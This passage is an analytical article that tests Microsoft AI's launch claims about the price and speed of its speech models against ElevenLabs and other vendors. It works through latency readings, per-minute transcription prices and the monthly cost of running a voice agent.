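The comparison also assumes that the two models sound about equally good. In Microsoft's own test with 4,000 listeners, 50.3% rated its synthetic speech as at least as human-like as recordings of people. But the test combined Flash with the slower model and compared them with human voices, not ElevenLabs' synthetic ones. A customer who finds Multilingual v2 the only ElevenLabs model that sounds good enough would save 81% by switching to Flash, unless they find Flash too flat to use.

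### What 55% faster could mean

Strictly, "55% faster" means 1.55 times the speed, so a job that took 100 milliseconds would take about 65. Many people use it to mean 55% less time, which would cut the same job to 45 milliseconds. 李's wording, that the speed rose by 55%, fits the strict meaning better.

Flash also has two published delays. Microsoft AI gives about 45 milliseconds for "model inference", while Le Fil IA reported about 150. The longer one probably includes the network or the time needed to produce enough sound to start playing. Together, the two meanings and the two delays give four possible speeds for the unnamed comparison model:

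| Flash's delay | Other model, if Flash has 1.55 times its speed | Other model, if Flash takes 55% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 45 ms | 70 ms | 100 ms |
| 150 ms | 232 ms | 333 ms |

The delays range from 70 to 333 milliseconds, so the claim could fit many models. It might not be about delay, because inference speed can also mean how many seconds of speech a model generates per second of computing. A caller would hardly notice an improvement in that rate if the model already generates speech faster than it plays.

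The previous Flash model is the most natural baseline, since companies often compare an update with its predecessor, but that reading also has a problem. If the new Flash takes 45 milliseconds, the old one would have taken 70 to 100. Microsoft AI said in July that the old Flash was twice as fast as MAI Voice 2, which would therefore have taken 140 to 200. Yet its successor, MAI-Voice-2.1, takes about 550. Microsoft may have accepted a much longer delay in return for more expressive speech, or it may have measured speed differently in July and October.

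To settle the comparison with ElevenLabs, someone would have to send the same sentences to both companies' models from the same place and measure how long each takes to return the first sound. Microsoft's 45 milliseconds can't replace that test, because it appears to leave out network delay, which affects every caller.

### The same percentages applied to live transcription

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming costs $0.54 an hour. Artificial Analysis converts this to $9.00 per 1,000 minutes in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026), and gives $6.50 for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime. Microsoft's model is therefore about 38% more expensive:

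9.00 / 6.50 ≈ 1.38

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming would have to cost $2.60 per 1,000 minutes, or about 16 cents an hour, to be 60% cheaper than ElevenLabs' model. Its actual price is more than three times that.

For $9.00 to be the 60% saving Suleyman claimed, the rival he had in mind would have to charge $22.50. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its streaming test in June, the models in it cost from $2 to $17.

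Scribe v2 Realtime costs more through the reseller LiveKit, which charges 1.05 cents a minute, or $10.50 per 1,000 minutes. A developer who buys it that way would save 14% by switching to Microsoft's model at Microsoft's own price, far less than the claimed 60%.

The speed claim doesn't fit live transcription either. ElevenLabs' model took 0.14 seconds to deliver its final transcript and Microsoft's took 0.13, which is 7% less time, or at most about 14% allowing for rounding in both measurements. To be 55% faster, Microsoft's model would have to take 0.09 seconds if that means 1.55 times the speed, or 0.063 seconds if it means 55% less time.

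### The monthly bill for 10,000 hours of calls

A company with 10,000 hours of calls a month has, on average, about 14 calls in progress at a time. If each call lasts five minutes, the company handles 120,000 calls a month. The table assumes the company sends each call to the model in full and pays the published price. The prices for Ink-2 and Muse are approximate. Soniox, another speech recognition company, had the cheapest model in the June test.

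| Model | Price per 1,000 minutes | Monthly bill | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | $9.00 | $5,400 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | $9.00 | $5,400 | 4.0% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | $6.50 | $3,900 | 3.6% |
| Deepgram Flux | $6.50 | $3,900 | 7.4% |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | $4 | $2,400 | 4.0% |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | $3 | $1,800 | 3.1% |
| Soniox | $2 | $1,200 | 11.9% |

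Microsoft's model costs $1,500 a month more than ElevenLabs', or 1.25 cents more per five-minute call. If it were 60% cheaper than ElevenLabs', it would cost $1,560 a month.

For the extra $1,500, the company gets fewer errors. If callers speak for half of each call, at 150 words a minute, they say 45 million words a month. With 11 fewer errors per thousand words, Microsoft's model would avoid about 495,000 errors, at a cost of 0.3 cents each. Even if only one in fifty of those errors mattered, the company would pay about 15 cents to avoid each one that did, which is less than a booking on the wrong day costs a restaurant.

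The higher price of Microsoft's model is harder to justify against Muse. Microsoft's model costs three times as much and makes six fewer errors per thousand words, so avoiding each error costs about 1.3 cents, or 67 cents for each one that matters. That might still be worth it to a bank that takes payment instructions by phone, but probably not to a restaurant, which can have its agent read the booking back to the caller.

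In June, Artificial Analysis picked out Ink-2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime as the best combinations of price and accuracy. By October, Meta's Muse was more accurate and cheaper than both, at less than half ElevenLabs' price. Another transcription model that undercut ElevenLabs would therefore not have been remarkable.

A higher price doesn't reliably buy a more accurate model. Google charges the same as Microsoft for a model that makes 60% more errors. Deepgram charges the same as ElevenLabs for Flux, which makes twice as many errors but is much faster. Accuracy can also improve without a change in price. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) describes the new model as twice as accurate as version 1.0 at the same price.

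### Finished recordings, where Microsoft is cheaper

Microsoft does undercut ElevenLabs on batch transcription. Microsoft AI launched MAI-Transcribe-2 in September at $0.10 an hour, and the standard price of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was $0.22. Microsoft's model was about 55% cheaper:

(0.22 − 0.10) / 0.22 ≈ 0.55

This 55% is a difference in price, so its match with the "55% faster" claim is almost certainly a coincidence. Microsoft says the batch model is seven times faster than Scribe v2, so "55% faster" would be a strange way to describe its speed.

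The saving was larger for customers who needed extra features. ElevenLabs charged another 5 cents an hour for a custom vocabulary list, which brought Scribe v2 to 27 cents. Microsoft AI advertises this feature as built into its model, so Microsoft was 63% cheaper for these customers. ElevenLabs also charged 7 cents an hour to detect names, payment details and similar items.

ElevenLabs' transcription prices may have fallen since then. Its latest price for generated speech is a fifth lower than in June. If the price of Scribe v2 fell by the same percentage, it would be just under 18 cents an hour, and Microsoft's price would still be 43% lower.

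Microsoft's low batch price is recent. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), MAI-Transcribe-1.5 cost $6 per 1,000 minutes in June, or 36 cents an hour. Microsoft therefore went from charging well over ElevenLabs' price to charging less than half of it within three months.

For a company that records its calls and only needs the text afterwards, the choice between batch and streaming matters more than the choice of supplier. Microsoft's batch model would transcribe 10,000 hours with fewer errors than its streaming model, and would cost $1,000 instead of $5,400. Part of the price difference is presumably because Microsoft has to keep computing capacity ready for the whole of a live call, including the silences, but can process recordings whenever processors are free.

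李 interprets the streaming model's price as a sign that Microsoft is competing on accuracy, delay and features for large companies, not on price alone. That seems right for live transcription, but it doesn't describe the company's whole audio business, because Microsoft AI advertised its batch model as having "the best price on the market".

### The cost of a voice agent that uses both models

Suleyman may have meant the release as a whole. Microsoft sells live transcription and Flash for use together in voice agents, so it makes sense to compare the pair's combined cost with that of ElevenLabs' equivalents.

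If the agent spoke for half of the same 10,000 hours of calls, at 1,000 characters a minute, it would generate 300 million characters of speech a month. The bill below uses ElevenLabs' latest list price of $40 per million characters and leaves out the cost of the language model that decides what to say.

| Transcription | Generated speech | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, $5,400 | Microsoft Flash, $4,500 | $9,900 |
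| ElevenLabs, $3,900 | ElevenLabs Flash, $12,000 | $15,900 |
| ElevenLabs, $3,900 | Microsoft Flash, $4,500 | $8,400 |
| Muse, $1,800 | Microsoft Flash, $4,500 | $6,300 |

Microsoft's transcription and speech models together cost 38% less than ElevenLabs'. At ElevenLabs' June price for speech, the saving would be 48%. Both figures are below 60% because Microsoft's higher price for transcription offsets part of the saving on speech. The more an agent talks, the closer the saving gets to 60%.

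A developer can buy the two models from different companies. The cheapest combination of Microsoft and ElevenLabs uses ElevenLabs for transcription and Microsoft for speech, the reverse of what someone would choose if they applied the launch percentages to transcription. It costs $1,500 a month less than buying both models from Microsoft, but the developer has to deal with two suppliers and gives up Microsoft's more accurate transcription.

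Few companies of this size would pay list prices. The largest plan on ElevenLabs' price list includes just under 25 million characters, and this agent would need twelve times as many. If the customer got the rate of $15 per million characters that ElevenLabs once offered its largest buyers, both companies would charge $4,500 for speech. ElevenLabs' pair would then cost $8,400 and Microsoft's $9,900. Microsoft might also offer a discount, so a buyer at this scale would need quotes from both companies to know whether any published percentage applies.

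### Prices after 31 December

The $0.54 hourly price for live transcription is temporary. Microsoft AI labels it "limited time", although 24/7 Wall St. calls it a list price, and 李 reports that the offer runs until the end of the year. Microsoft AI doesn't give a price for January on its product page. A company transcribing 10,000 hours of calls a month would pay $1,000 more each month for every 10 cents added to the hourly price. Prices usually rise when a promotion ends, but Microsoft would have to lower its price to 39 cents to match ElevenLabs' October price.

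Microsoft's offer on MAI-Transcribe-2 also expires at the end of the year. If the price then rose to the $0.36 an hour that Microsoft charged for the model's predecessor, it would be 64% higher than Scribe v2's price in June. But on 3 December Microsoft announced MAI-Transcribe-2.5 at the same $0.10 an hour, without giving an end date. Batch customers can therefore probably keep the low price by moving to the newer model, though Microsoft could change that price after the public preview.

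The price of Flash looks the most stable of the three. Microsoft has charged $15 per million characters for Flash, its fast speech model, since July and doesn't describe the price as promotional. Microsoft AI will retire the previous Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 31 December. Customers who move to the new version will pay the same price and get 23 languages instead of 15.
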